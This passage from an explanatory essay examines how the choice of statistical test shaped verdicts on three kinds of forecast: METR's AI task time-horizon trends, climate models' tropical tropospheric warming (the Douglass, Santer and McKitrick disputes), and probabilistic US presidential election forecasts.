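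New models provided a better test. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at its inflection point. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after the inflection point, and METR puts the model's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so an S-curve that passes close to GPT-5 must have a ceiling of less than about four and a half hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, well above that ceiling. Astral Codex Ten also reports that the S-curve did not fit the next model to appear after the analysis.

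But the exponential did not predict 12 hours either. Six months after GPT-5, a doubling every seven months gives about 4 hours. By then, METR (2026) had revised its doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, which gives about 6 hours. The new result therefore counts against an early plateau without showing that the exponential forecast was right. Some of the gap may come from the measurements. METR had enlarged its set of tasks, and the essay warns against taking the 12 hours literally, because there were few very long tasks and people had often only guessed how long those tasks take.

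Ge and colleagues also offered a second model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for language models' basic ability and one for their trained reasoning. Its projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026, so earlier results could do little to show which forecast was more accurate. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it was running out of suitable tasks just before the two forecasts were due to diverge.

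In November METR released a new version with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress is still rapid and is getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The predicted plateau had not arrived, at least on tasks that a computer can check.

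The growth rate has held up better than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used proper scoring rules on held-out data to compare several ways of calculating horizons. Their own methods predicted success on tasks better than METR's. They also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so a tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They did not dispute the exponential growth, and their comparison doesn't test whether it will continue.

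A forecast can also beat its rival on a benchmark but do badly on the work that people care about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

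## How did the choice of test change the verdict on climate models?

As with the comparison of curves for METR's data, the verdict on climate models depended on how errors were measured. Three groups examined whether the models matched past warming in the tropical troposphere, the lower part of the atmosphere. They used overlapping data and asked much the same question, but reached opposite conclusions because they judged the gap between models and observations against different standard errors.

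Climate models predict that when the surface of the tropics warms, the air several kilometres up warms more, because rising moist air releases heat as its water vapour condenses. Early satellite and balloon records suggested that this air had warmed less than the surface since 1979. The physicist Fred Singer said that the mismatch "clearly falsifies the hypothesis of anthropogenic greenhouse warming".

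The satellites measure the strength of microwaves emitted by oxygen, which depends on the air's temperature. Researchers must correct the measurements for drifting orbits and differences between successive satellites. For 1979–1999, a group at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) found that the tropical lower troposphere had warmed by 0.060 °C per decade. Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), a company in California, processed the same kind of measurements differently and found 0.166 °C per decade.

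### Seven standard errors or one

In 2007 David Douglass, Singer and two colleagues compared 22 models with the observations. Their null hypothesis was that the average of the models' trends equalled the observed trend. Their test statistic was

(average model trend − observed trend) / (s/√n),

where n is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of their trends. The model trends covered 1979–1999 and the observed trends 1979–2004. They concluded that models and observations "disagree to a statistically significant extent".

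Santer, Thorne and colleagues (2008) repeated the test in *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere*, using 49 runs of 19 models and comparing models and observations over the same period, January 1979 to December 1999. For the lower troposphere, the models' average trend was 0.215 °C per decade and the standard deviation of their trends, s, was 0.092, so the standard error was 0.092/√19, or 0.021. The models failed the test against both observational datasets, because the UAH trend was about seven standard errors below their average and the RSS trend was more than two below.

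But Santer and colleagues objected that Douglass's formula treats the observed trend as exact. El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, heats the tropical air for months. A few El Niños near the start or end of a 21-year record can change its trend considerably. One month's temperature also resembles the next: in the UAH record, successive months' departures from the trend line have a correlation of 0.891. The 252 months are therefore worth only about

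252 × (1 − 0.891) / (1 + 0.891) = 14.5

independent ones. Allowing for this raises the standard error of the UAH trend from 0.031 to 0.138. Santer and colleagues added this uncertainty to the formula, which gave

(0.215 − 0.060) / √(0.021² + 0.138²) = 0.155 / 0.140 = 1.11.

The null hypothesis was that the models' average response to outside influences, such as greenhouse gases, matched the real atmosphere's response. Rejecting it at the 5% level required a statistic above about 2.2, and the statistic for RSS was only 0.37.

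They also tested each of the 49 runs separately, with the null hypothesis that its trend differed from the observed one only by chance. They rejected this hypothesis for one run using the UAH data and for none using the RSS data.

### Why adding good models made the first test harsher

The standard error of an average measures how precisely the tester knows that average, not how far a single observed trend might stray from it by chance.

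Suppose every model is perfect. Over a given period, the trends in each model run and in the real atmosphere vary by chance around 0.20 °C per decade, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A tester runs each model once and rejects the models if the observed trend is more than two standard errors from the models' average trend.

| Number of models | Range allowed by the standard error of the average | Perfect models rejected | Range that also allows for chance in the observed trend | Perfect models rejected |
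|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±0.10 | 37% | ±0.22 | 5% |
| 25 | ±0.04 | 69% | ±0.20 | 5% |
| 100 | ±0.02 | 84% | ±0.20 | 5% |
| 400 | ±0.01 | 92% | ±0.20 | 5% |

Adding models makes the estimate of their average trend more precise, but natural variability still affects the atmosphere's single observed trend as much as before. Santer and colleagues found the same problem with simulated temperature records that all came from one statistical process. At a nominal 5% level, Douglass's test rejected 65% of the time with 19 records and 84% with 100. The rejection rate of their own version stayed within one or two percentage points of its stated level.

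A more striking example comes from a real model, which Japan's Meteorological Research Institute ran five times with the same physics and outside influences but different starting conditions. The trends were 0.042, 0.348, 0.277, 0.362 and 0.371 °C per decade. If the first run were the real atmosphere and the other four were the models, Douglass's formula would put the gap between the first trend and the average of the others at about 14 standard errors. The test would reject the model even though the same model had produced all five runs.

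### What the 2008 test could detect

Santer and colleagues corrected a test that rejected good models far too often, but the corrected test had little power to reject bad ones. Stephen McIntyre, who runs the blog Climate Audit, and the economist Ross McKitrick noted in *An updated comparison of model ensemble and observed temperature trends* (2009) that with the larger standard errors, none of the satellite trends to 1999 differed significantly from zero either. The record was compatible with both the models' rate of warming and no warming, much like Trenberth's rainfall data.

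The UAH standard error gives a rough idea of the test's power. If the tropical troposphere had been warming at half the models' average rate, the test would have rejected the models about 11% of the time. If it had not been warming at all, the test would have rejected them about 30% of the time. A pass was therefore only about 1.07 times as likely if the models were right as if they warmed twice as fast as the real troposphere. The pass showed that Douglass's evidence against the models was much weaker than it looked, but it provided almost no evidence for them.

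The same paper contained a better test, which compared the observed gap between surface and tropospheric warming with the gap in the models. El Niño warms both the surface and the air above it, so subtracting one temperature from the other removes much of the variation they share. For UAH, this cut the standard error of the observed trend from 0.138 to between 0.036 and 0.040.

The models passed against all four surface temperature records with RSS data (statistics from 0.12 to 0.75) and failed against all four with UAH data (2.68 to 3.52). The RSS passes were more informative than the earlier ones. With the newest of the sea-surface records, for example, the test had about 64% power to reject the models if the air aloft was warming no faster than the surface.

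Santer and colleagues' conclusion that there was "no longer a serious discrepancy" depended on trusting RSS more than UAH. They did so partly because newer balloon records agreed better with RSS. In addition, the UAH data showed the air aloft warming more than the surface from month to month and year to year, but not over decades, and nobody had identified a mechanism that would cause this difference. The argument about mechanisms is sensible, but it relies on the theory behind the models, so it isn't an independent check of them.

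Douglass's group had also been selective about data. Santer and colleagues noted that the group had access to three versions of one Austrian balloon dataset but presented only the oldest, which showed little warming. The two newer versions showed warming that peaked at more than 0.6 °C per decade at a height of about 12 kilometres.

### Ten more years of data

If a model passed a test because the test had low power, a longer record may reverse the result. In *The Consistency of Modeled and Observed Temperature Trends in the Tropical Troposphere*, McIntyre and McKitrick (2009) kept Santer's test and extended the satellite data to June 2009. Most of the model runs stopped in 1999, so McIntyre and McKitrick assumed that the modelled trends had continued, an assumption that Santer and colleagues had considered reasonable in their supplement.

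| Satellite record | Model average, °C per decade | Observed trend to June 2009 | Test statistic, data to 1999 | Test statistic, data to June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAH, lower troposphere | 0.215 | 0.051 | 1.11 | 2.42 |
| RSS, lower troposphere | 0.215 | 0.140 | 0.37 | 1.08 |
| UAH, mid-troposphere | 0.199 | 0.021 | 1.19 | 2.72 |
| RSS, mid-troposphere | 0.199 | 0.104 | 0.44 | 1.41 |

Both UAH comparisons now rejected the models at the 5% level, but neither RSS comparison did. The observed UAH trend in the lower troposphere had barely changed, but the standard error of the gap between the modelled and observed trends had fallen from 0.140 to about 0.068. The test's chance of rejecting the models if the real warming rate were half theirs had risen, but only to about 33%, so passing the RSS comparisons was also weak evidence for the models.

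The *International Journal of Climatology*, which had published Santer's paper, rejected two versions of this comment. According to Climate Audit's *McKitrick et al (2010) accepted by Atmos Sci Lett* (2010), one referee called this kind of test a "cul-de-sac". He wanted a test of the ratio of warming aloft to warming at the surface, because all the models agree much more closely on that ratio than on the warming itself. The ratio may well be a better thing to test, but that didn't justify leaving readers unaware that some of the published passes had become failures.

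McKitrick, McIntyre and Herman (2010), in *Panel and Multivariate Methods for Tests of Trend Equivalence*, then used two methods from econometrics on data for 1979–2009. Their null hypothesis was that the models and the observations had the same trend. The first method fits trend lines to all the series together. In simplified form, the equation for the temperature in month t is

temperature = a + b × t + M × (c + d × t) + error,

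where M is 1 for a model series and 0 for an observed one. The number d is the difference between the two trends, so the null hypothesis is d = 0, and the test statistic is the estimate of d divided by its standard error. That standard error comes from the scatter of all the series around their lines, allowing for correlations between series and between months. If the null hypothesis is true, every series carries information about the same trend, so the method can estimate it more precisely than a comparison of two series could.

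The second method compares the trend in the models' average with the trend in the observations' average. It doesn't require the tester to specify how one month's error relates to the next, whereas Santer's correction assumes a simple pattern. Both methods rejected the null hypothesis at the 1% level. The models' trends were about twice as large as the observed trends in the lower troposphere and four times as large in the mid-troposphere.

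The extra years mattered more than the new methods. On the shorter record, McKitrick and colleagues confirmed Santer's finding of no significant difference. The results changed "with the addition of another decade of data", according to a passage from the paper that a reader quoted on Climate Audit.

With the full data, Santer's method would have supported Douglass's conclusion for the UAH data but not for the RSS data, so McKitrick (2018) is only partly right to say that it would have supported Douglass. Douglass's own test would still have been invalid because it treated the observed trend as exact, which McIntyre and McKitrick had themselves agreed in 2009 was wrong.

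### Did disagreement between the models help them pass?

Critics suspected that models could pass by disagreeing with one another so much that almost any observation would fall within their range. In a comment on Climate Audit's *Ross on Panel Regressions* (2010), the policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr. gave an example of 55 forecasts with an average of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.21. He then added 55 nonsense forecasts, which left the average unchanged but raised the standard deviation to 1.0. An observed value of −0.3 would be 2.3 standard deviations from the average of the original forecasts but only 0.5 from the average of the enlarged set, so the forecasts would pass only after the nonsense was added.

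This is a good objection to any test based only on whether the observation lies within the models' range, but it doesn't explain why the models passed Santer's test of their average. They passed because the observed trend was so uncertain. Disagreement between models contributed only about 2% of the variance in the UAH calculation, and doubling that disagreement would have lowered the statistic only from 1.11 to 1.07.

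The modellers also answered the objection itself by arguing that much of the spread reflects real variability. Trends in the five runs of a single Japanese model ranged from 0.042 to 0.371 °C per decade. Their standard deviation was 0.138, which happens to equal the standard error that Santer and colleagues calculated for the UAH trend by a different method. A model that gave the same trend every time would be less realistic, because the real climate also has El Niños.

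However, some of the spread had nothing to do with natural variability. Modelers had tried to include the cooling effect of two large volcanic eruptions in only 9 of Santer's 19 models, and roughly half the models left out the loss of ozone in the stratosphere. Running each model many times can separate natural variability from differences between models. If none of a model's runs comes near the observed trend, disagreement among the other models doesn't make that model consistent with the observations.

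McKitrick's more fundamental objection, made on Climate Audit, was that if a test assumes the models differ from one another, passing it can't show that they agree with the observations. He was right that passing such a test can't vindicate every model. But the average of several models can be right even if each one is wrong, and it makes sense to test whether it is. Another commenter pointed out that McKitrick's own null hypothesis, that every model has exactly the true trend, is certain to be rejected once there are enough models, much as any useful model fails an exact test in a large enough sample.

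The three groups defined agreement with the observations differently. Douglass required the observed trend to be very close to the models' average. Santer and colleagues required only that natural variability could account for the gap, while McKitrick and colleagues tested whether the models and observations had the same trend. RealClimate (2008), a blog by climate scientists, summarised Santer's result as "no clear discrepancy". *Tropospheric Temperature Trends*, a 2011 post on Judith Curry's blog, quotes a scientific review that came close to treating uncertainty as support for the models. The review said that the uncertainty of models and observations was "wide enough", and their trends close enough, to support a finding of no fundamental discrepancy.

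### The gap today

The discrepancy persists. In 2022, *Internal variability and forcing influence model-satellite differences* put the models' tropical tropospheric warming since 1979 at about twice that in the satellite records. Spencer (2026), in *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, extends the comparison to 2025 and calls the result an "epic" failure of the models. Most recent research is about why the gap exists.

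Natural variability in the Pacific is part of the explanation. In 2021, *Natural variability contributes to model–satellite differences in tropical tropospheric warming* examined the latest generation of models and found that 13% of their runs had trends within the range of the satellite records. Runs with relatively little warming aloft also had little warming in the central and eastern tropical Pacific, as the real ocean did. This similarity at the surface is better evidence than the 13% alone, because runs could have matched the satellite trends with the wrong surface pattern.

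The matching runs came from some models with high climate sensitivity and some with low. Climate sensitivity is the amount of warming that a given rise in carbon dioxide eventually causes. A model's success on this test is therefore weak evidence that it predicts the right amount of future warming.

Errors in the data given to the models explain another part of the gap. Modellers supply estimates of past smoke from burning vegetation, and the way these estimates change over time artificially increased the simulated warming by 0.04 °C per decade. The size of the effect varies between models, but the latest generation all use the same emissions data, so averaging the models won't remove it. The 2022 paper concludes that natural variability and uncertainty about such outside influences "largely explain" the gap. *Discovering the causes for model-observation discrepancy in tropical tropospheric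 warming trends* cites natural variability in the Pacific and possible biases in the satellite data.

This combination is now the favoured explanation for the tropical troposphere as a whole, but it probably doesn't account for all the excess warming at the top. Modellers can test the Pacific explanation by giving their models the observed sea-surface temperatures, so that the simulated ocean has the right pattern. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) reports that physics-based models run this way still overestimate warming in the tropical upper troposphere by almost a factor of two. The excess was similar in runs that held greenhouse gases, smoke and other outside influences at pre-industrial levels while sea temperatures changed as observed, so errors in the smoke data can't be the main cause of this part of the gap.

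*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) points instead to how models represent clouds and convection, the rising of warm, moist air. These processes are too small for a global model to simulate directly, so modellers approximate them. The paper cites earlier studies that identify these approximations as the cause, though it notes that the result is sensitive to the sea temperatures supplied and to natural variability.

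Models that learn from past weather data do better on this test. Two of them, ACE2 and NeuralGCM, reproduced the warming aloft more accurately than the physics-based models, but they had been trained on the same reconstruction of past weather that the researchers used to judge them. ACE2 also failed to reproduce the warming near the surface of the tropical oceans. Repeated runs of some learned models also vary widely, which makes it easier for the observed trend to fall within their range. NeuralGCM's runs differed by 0.5 °C over 34 years in the upper troposphere, compared with 0.2 °C for physics-based models. Runs of another learned model, ArchesWeather-V2, varied just as widely, but their range still did not include the observed trend.

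## What can be said for US presidential election forecasts?

With ten more years of satellite data, some climate models that had passed earlier tests failed. Forecasters of US presidential elections get only two or three new results in that time. The best known, the website FiveThirtyEight, published its first presidential forecast in 2008. It used polls to estimate each candidate's probability of winning, as *The Economist* and others later did.

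In August 2024, the political scientists Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argued in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that nobody can yet tell whether the probabilities in these forecasts are any good. They estimated that finding out will take decades for the easiest comparisons and millennia for the hardest.

### Beating a coin

Grimmer and colleagues first compared a forecaster with a pundit who picks winners by tossing a coin. They assumed that the forecaster has a fixed chance of picking the winner, that the two guess independently, and that the elections are independent of one another. These assumptions are generous because they make every election as informative as it could be. Grimmer and colleagues then calculated how many elections it would take for the forecaster to have a 95% chance of picking more winners than the pundit.

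FiveThirtyEight's favourite won three of the four elections from 2008 to 2020, so suppose a forecaster is right 75% of the time and is compared with a coin flip. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance (0.75 × 0.5) of being ahead and a 12.5% chance of being behind. Otherwise they are level. The chance of being ahead reaches 95% after 24 elections, or 96 years. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time needs 6 elections to reach that chance, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 559.

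A 95% chance that a skilled forecaster will be ahead differs from a test at the 5% level because it doesn't account for how often an unskilled one gets ahead by luck. If both contestants toss coins, each has a 44% chance of leading after 24 elections, so a lead at that point is only about twice as likely for the 75% forecaster as for a second coin-tosser.

The more usual test compares the forecaster with a coin rather than with the pundit. Over 24 elections, a forecaster needs at least 17 correct picks to reject "no better than a coin" at the 5% level, and a forecaster who is right 75% of the time has a 77% chance of getting that many. Because elections are four years apart, this test still takes about a century.

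### The oracle and the 85% forecaster

Grimmer and colleagues next looked at the probabilities themselves. They supposed that the favourite has an 89% chance in every election, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. One forecaster, the "oracle", always gives 89%, and a rival always gives a lower figure. They asked how long it would take for the oracle to have a 95% chance of a better average score than the rival.

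The oracle correctly gives favourites an 89% chance of winning. It gets a better Brier score than a rival if favourites win more often than the midpoint between the two forecasts. Against a rival who says 50%, the midpoint is 69.5%, and the oracle needs only seven elections to come out ahead reliably. Against one who says 85%, the midpoint is 87%, so a little bad luck puts the rival ahead, and the oracle needs 647 elections, or 2,588 years.

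The paper reports identical waiting times for the average absolute error, on the grounds that a larger absolute error always means a larger squared one. That is true of a single forecast but not of an average. Write x for the share of elections that favourites win and g for the rival's forecast. The oracle's average absolute error minus the rival's is

(0.89 − g) × (1 − 2x).

This is negative for any rival below 89% whenever x is more than one half. The oracle therefore beats the 85% forecaster in exactly the records where it beats the 50% forecaster. It takes three elections for the chance of such a record to exceed 95%.

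| Rival's forecast | Favourites must win more than (Brier score) | Elections needed, Brier score | Elections needed, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.5% | 7 | 3 |
| 70% | 79.5% | 25 | 3 |
| 80% | 84.5% | 123 | 3 |
| 85% | 87% | 647 | 3 |

(After four elections the chance in the last column dips to 94%, because two wins and two losses would be a tie. From five elections on it stays above 95%.)

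The published times are therefore right for the Brier score but wrong for absolute error. Evaluators can't save 2,576 years by switching to absolute error, because it is not a proper scoring rule. Someone who says 100% every time has an expected absolute error of 0.11, which is better than the 0.196 of the oracle, who states the true probability.

The figure of 2,588 years is also less serious than it sounds, because it is the time needed to detect a 4-point error, which hardly any voter would act on. A 39-point error would take 28 years to detect.

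### Fifty states are not fifty tests

Forecasters also predict the result in each state, which seems to provide plenty of data. But a polling error in Michigan usually comes with a similar one in Wisconsin. Suppose a forecaster calls N states in each of T elections. Every call has the same chance of being right, the variance of a single call is σ², and any two calls in the same election have a correlation of ρ. Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of the share of correct calls as

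σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T.

Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which only more elections can reduce. The formula implies that N states provide as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent results. With a correlation of 0.2, the 50 states and the District of Columbia are equivalent to 4.6 independent results. Splitting them into 3,000 counties would raise this only to 5 if the correlation stayed the same, and the correlation would probably rise.

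Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) had made the same point in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* about a FiveThirtyEight calibration chart. The chart covered hundreds of thousands of predictions, but many were daily updates about the same contest, and all the contests were in a few election years.

In the formula, ρ is the correlation between correct calls, which can be lower than the correlation between votes. Suppose a forecaster gives Donald Trump a 25% chance in one state and 75% in another. A late swing to Trump makes a wrong call more likely in the first state and less likely in the second, so the errors partly offset each other. The errors add up when the forecaster favours the same party in all the close states.

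To get more realistic figures, Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and used it to simulate 4,000 years of elections, with correlated results across states. They then measured how long it would take to show that the model was better than its rivals. With state-level Brier scores, it took 21 elections (84 years) to show this against *The Economist*'s forecast and 14 elections (56 years) against FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast. With squared error in electoral votes, it took 302 elections against *The Economist*'s forecast.

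By these figures, using state results cuts the wait from 1,208 years to 84, a bigger improvement than the paper's abstract suggests. But a forecaster who does better in the average state can still be worse at predicting who wins the presidency, because a few large swing states decide the outcome.

Another way to get more data is to pool presidential elections with other kinds. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) covers races for president, senator and governor from 2004 to 2022. A good record in Senate races is some reason to trust a forecaster's methods, but Grimmer and colleagues warn that models that do well in other elections may not do well in presidential ones.

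### Margins instead of winners

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who works on *The Economist*'s forecast, accepted much of this. But in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, Gelman (2024) objected that the comparison with a coin ignores most of the evidence, because it records only who won, while forecasters also predict the margin. In 1984 a good model could predict that Ronald Reagan would get about 60% of the two-party vote, and tossing a coin to predict that election would have been ridiculous. Gelman also saw no reason to demand a 95% chance of the better record.

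Grimmer and colleagues' paper allows a rough check of Gelman's proposal because it lists the errors of "fundamentals" forecasts, which rely on the economy and the incumbent party's performance rather than mainly on polls. From 1992 to 2020, the average forecast of this kind missed the two-party vote share by 2.1 percentage points. A prediction of 50% for each party every time would have missed by 2.3 points. So judging these forecasts by vote share doesn't by itself show that they beat an uninformed guess, at least in a period without landslides.

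Forecasts based on polls did better. From 2008 to 2020 they missed by about 0.8 points on average, compared with 2.3 for the 50% guess, and they were closer in all four elections. If they had no advantage, they would be closer in all four one time in 16. That is still not significant at the 5% level, but it is considerably better evidence than picking three of the four winners, which a coin would match or beat 31% of the time.

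Grimmer and colleagues replied that it would take 48 years to distinguish a model that had picked 85% of winners since 1980 from the coin, and longer if the pundit could recognise an obvious landslide. Gelman answered that this calculation again counted only winners. He conceded that if every future election is as close as those of 2016 and 2020, national forecasts won't be much better than coin flips. In a close election, the winner is hard to predict even for a forecaster who has the vote share nearly right.

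### A pundit who remembers the last election

Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight pointed out to Gelman that predicting by coin toss makes no use of the fact that Wyoming votes Republican and Connecticut votes Democratic. In 2020 FiveThirtyEight called 53 of 56 contests correctly (the 50 states, the District of Columbia, and five congressional districts in Maine and Nebraska that award their own electoral votes). A pundit who tossed a separate coin for each contest would do that well about 4 times in 10 trillion. Correlation between the states doesn't weaken this result, because the coin tosses are independent however the states vote.

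One election is therefore enough to reject "no better than a coin in each state", but a coin is a weak benchmark. Morris suggested comparing forecasters with a smarter pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time. That pundit would have called 50 of the 56 contests correctly in 2020. FiveThirtyEight and the pundit disagreed about nine contests, and FiveThirtyEight got six of them right. Nine coin tosses would produce six or more heads 25% of the time. Even this comparison overstates the evidence for FiveThirtyEight, because it treats the nine contests as independent. FiveThirtyEight picked Biden and the pundit picked Trump in all nine, so a single national swing could have decided most of them.

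### A good vote forecast with a doubtful probability

Suppose a forecaster's predicted vote shares have been close to the results for ten elections. The forecast probability that a candidate wins could still be far off, because it also depends on how large the forecaster expects the errors to be.

Gelman, Hullman and colleagues give an example from 2020. A forecaster expects Biden to get 54% of the two-party vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Because of the Electoral College, Biden needs 51.7% to win. A normal distribution then gives him an 87.5% chance of winning. If the expected share falls by half a point, the chance drops to 82%. If instead the standard deviation is 3 points, the chance drops to 77%.

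Ten elections give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation of forecast errors. If the estimate is 2 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 3.5 points, and Biden's chance of winning could be anything from 95% to 74%. This calculation assumes that the forecaster has no systematic bias and that polling has not changed in 40 years, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Grimmer and colleagues mainly replied that models of the vote teach political scientists something, but that it was "a leap" from there to justifying the probabilities. Gelman basically agreed, and also agreed that nobody can choose between reasonable forecasts on their record alone.

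Forecasters can find some faults in a model before the election. In 2020 FiveThirtyEight's model implied that if Trump won California, he would still have a 30% chance of losing the election. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues found this implausible, because such a win would almost certainly be part of a national landslide. The 30% figure suggested that the model assumed too little correlation between states. An early version of *The Economist*'s model gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote. Its team thought that was too high, looked for the cause and found bugs in their code, and the corrected model gave him a 98% chance.

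### One forecast that passed and failed

*The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024* (2023) reports two tests of the null hypothesis that FiveThirtyEight's final forecasts for 2020 were correct.

The first test counted the contests FiveThirtyEight called wrong. If its state probabilities were right, it should have missed about 5.2 of the 56 contests on average, and it missed three. If the state outcomes were independent, a forecaster with the right probabilities would miss three or fewer 24% of the time, so the test did not reject the forecast.

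The other test used vote shares. FiveThirtyEight had published a range for Trump's share in each state. The researchers worked out a full distribution from each range and found where the actual result fell in it. If the distributions were right, the results would fall at the 50th percentile on average. They fell at about the 70th, and Trump beat the forecast in 47 of 51 places. The forecast failed the test, with a p-value of 1.6%.

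Both verdicts can be correct, because an error of two points rarely changes the winner. Trump got 63.8% of the vote in Idaho instead of the predicted 59.5%, but the forecast still had the right winner.

However, the 1.6% depends on how closely the states' errors move together. The researchers had no direct data on this, so they estimated it from the record of which states had chosen the same winners since 1976, and roughly doubled the standard error. By the variance formula, that implies an average correlation of only about 0.06. The p-value would exceed 5% if the correlation was above 0.10, and would be about 15% at 0.2. Swings in the vote are highly correlated between states, so a higher figure is plausible. Gelman judged the national error of about two points to be within the forecast's stated uncertainty, and didn't count 2020 as a failure.

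### Surviving several elections

In *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, Berry (2024) argues, contrary to Grimmer and colleagues, that various statistical methods allow timely evaluation. Berry also argues that key forecasts that have survived many election cycles are likely to be informative.

A single election can rule out an extreme forecast. In 2016, some forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning, while FiveThirtyEight gave Trump about 30%. Trump's victory was therefore about 30 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under the 99% forecasts. A forecaster who avoids such large misses for several elections has probably learned not to be wildly overconfident.

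A good record is weaker evidence of skill if many forecasters started out and people only remember the successful ones. If 1,000 pundits toss coins to predict ten elections, there is a 62% chance that at least one has a perfect record. *Predicting Every Election Since 1916* takes this to an extreme with a random number generator that "predicts" the winners of all 28 elections from 1916 to 2024 when its starting value is 824050438. With two candidates in each election, about one starting value in 268 million would work, and a computer can try that many.

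The value of a forecaster's record also depends on which elections it includes. The historian Allan Lichtman's "13 keys to the presidency" are a checklist that supposedly picked every winner for several decades. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues reply that landslides such as 1964, 1972 and 1984 were easy to call, and that calling a near-tie such as 2000 deserves no more credit than calling a coin toss.

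### The 2024 election

The 2024 election did little to settle the dispute. The main poll-based models ended the campaign close to 50–50, and neither outcome of a single event can reject a 50% forecast. Many people still thought that the forecasters had failed again when Trump won all seven swing states.

The clean sweep of the seven states is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it looks, because the forecasters had not treated the states as independent. If the states had been independent coin tosses, one candidate or the other would have won all seven only one time in 64. *Aiming your gatling guns in the wrong direction* (2025) points out that the forecasters had all described a Republican sweep as plausible, and that a swing of two percentage points would have changed the winner.

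Betting markets had put Trump's chances higher than the poll-based models did. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) compared the forecasts over the last 30 days of the campaign, using data that included trading records from the betting exchange Kalshi. In the national race, Polymarket had a Brier score of 0.166 and Kalshi 0.185, while the three poll-based models scored from 0.241 to 0.252 (lower is better). Kalshi also beat both models that made state-level forecasts in each of the seven swing states.

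The national comparison contains 30 daily scores but only one outcome. A constant 60% forecast for Trump scores 0.16 because he won, and would have scored 0.36 if he had lost. A constant 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The ranking therefore mostly reflects who gave Trump the higher probability. His victory was 1.2 times as probable under the 60% forecast as under the 50% one, which is hardly any evidence that markets forecast better.

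Crane and Strumpf also calculated the return from trusting a poll-based model and betting against Kalshi's prices every day. In the national race, this strategy lost between 92 and 100 cents of every dollar. But nearly all the bets were on Kamala Harris, at about 43 cents for a contract that paid $1 if she won. If she had won, the strategy would have more than doubled the money.

But in 24 races for the House of Representatives, FiveThirtyEight's score of 0.192 was better than Kalshi's 0.241. Crane and Strumpf attribute this to thin trading, since the House contracts had been open for only six days. They may be right, but they acknowledge that the sample is too small to rule out bad luck.

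Crane had also published his own forecast, which made Trump about a 2-to-1 favourite. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) credits him with doing better than the best-known forecasters. The election result favours his forecast over a 50–50 forecast by a likelihood ratio of only about 4 to 3.

### What each side may conclude

Grimmer and colleagues ask forecasters to reject the null hypothesis that their forecasts are no better than chance. People who defend a forecast often start from the null hypothesis that it is right, and note that nothing has contradicted it. The table shows which records would lead us to reject each hypothesis at the 5% level, taking "right" to mean that the forecaster picks the winner 75% of the time.

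| Elections | Rejects "no better than a coin" | Rejects "right 75% of the time" | Rejects neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (16 years) | impossible | 0 correct | 1 to 4 correct |
| 10 (40 years) | 9 or 10 correct | 4 or fewer correct | 5 to 8 correct |
| 20 (80 years) | 15 or more correct | 11 or fewer correct | 12 to 14 correct |

FiveThirtyEight picked the winner in three elections out of four. That record rejects neither the hypothesis that it is right 75% of the time nor the hypothesis that it does no better than a coin toss. The likelihood ratio favours the 75% hypothesis by about 1.7 to 1. Even after ten elections, a forecaster who really is right 75% of the time has a 74% chance of a record that rejects neither hypothesis.

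On this evidence, critics can say that nobody has shown the probabilities to be accurate, but not that the forecasts are no better than guessing, because even a skilled forecaster would probably not have been able to prove it by now. The results are compatible with the forecasters' probabilities, but also with quite different ones. An equivalence test of a 70% forecast with a 10-point margin needs about 180 events, which would take about 720 years of presidential elections.

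Grimmer's *Don’t trust the election forecasts* gives another reason for putting the burden of proof on forecasters. In one experiment, more than a third of people confused a candidate's chance of winning with the expected share of the vote. In another, participants in a made-up election were less likely to vote when their side had a high probability of winning. If forecasts keep real voters at home, it is reasonable to ask for proof that they are accurate. But this argument is about the harm forecasts do, and it would apply equally to accurate ones. Gelman answers that journalists and gamblers will combine the polls anyway, so someone may as well do it carefully.

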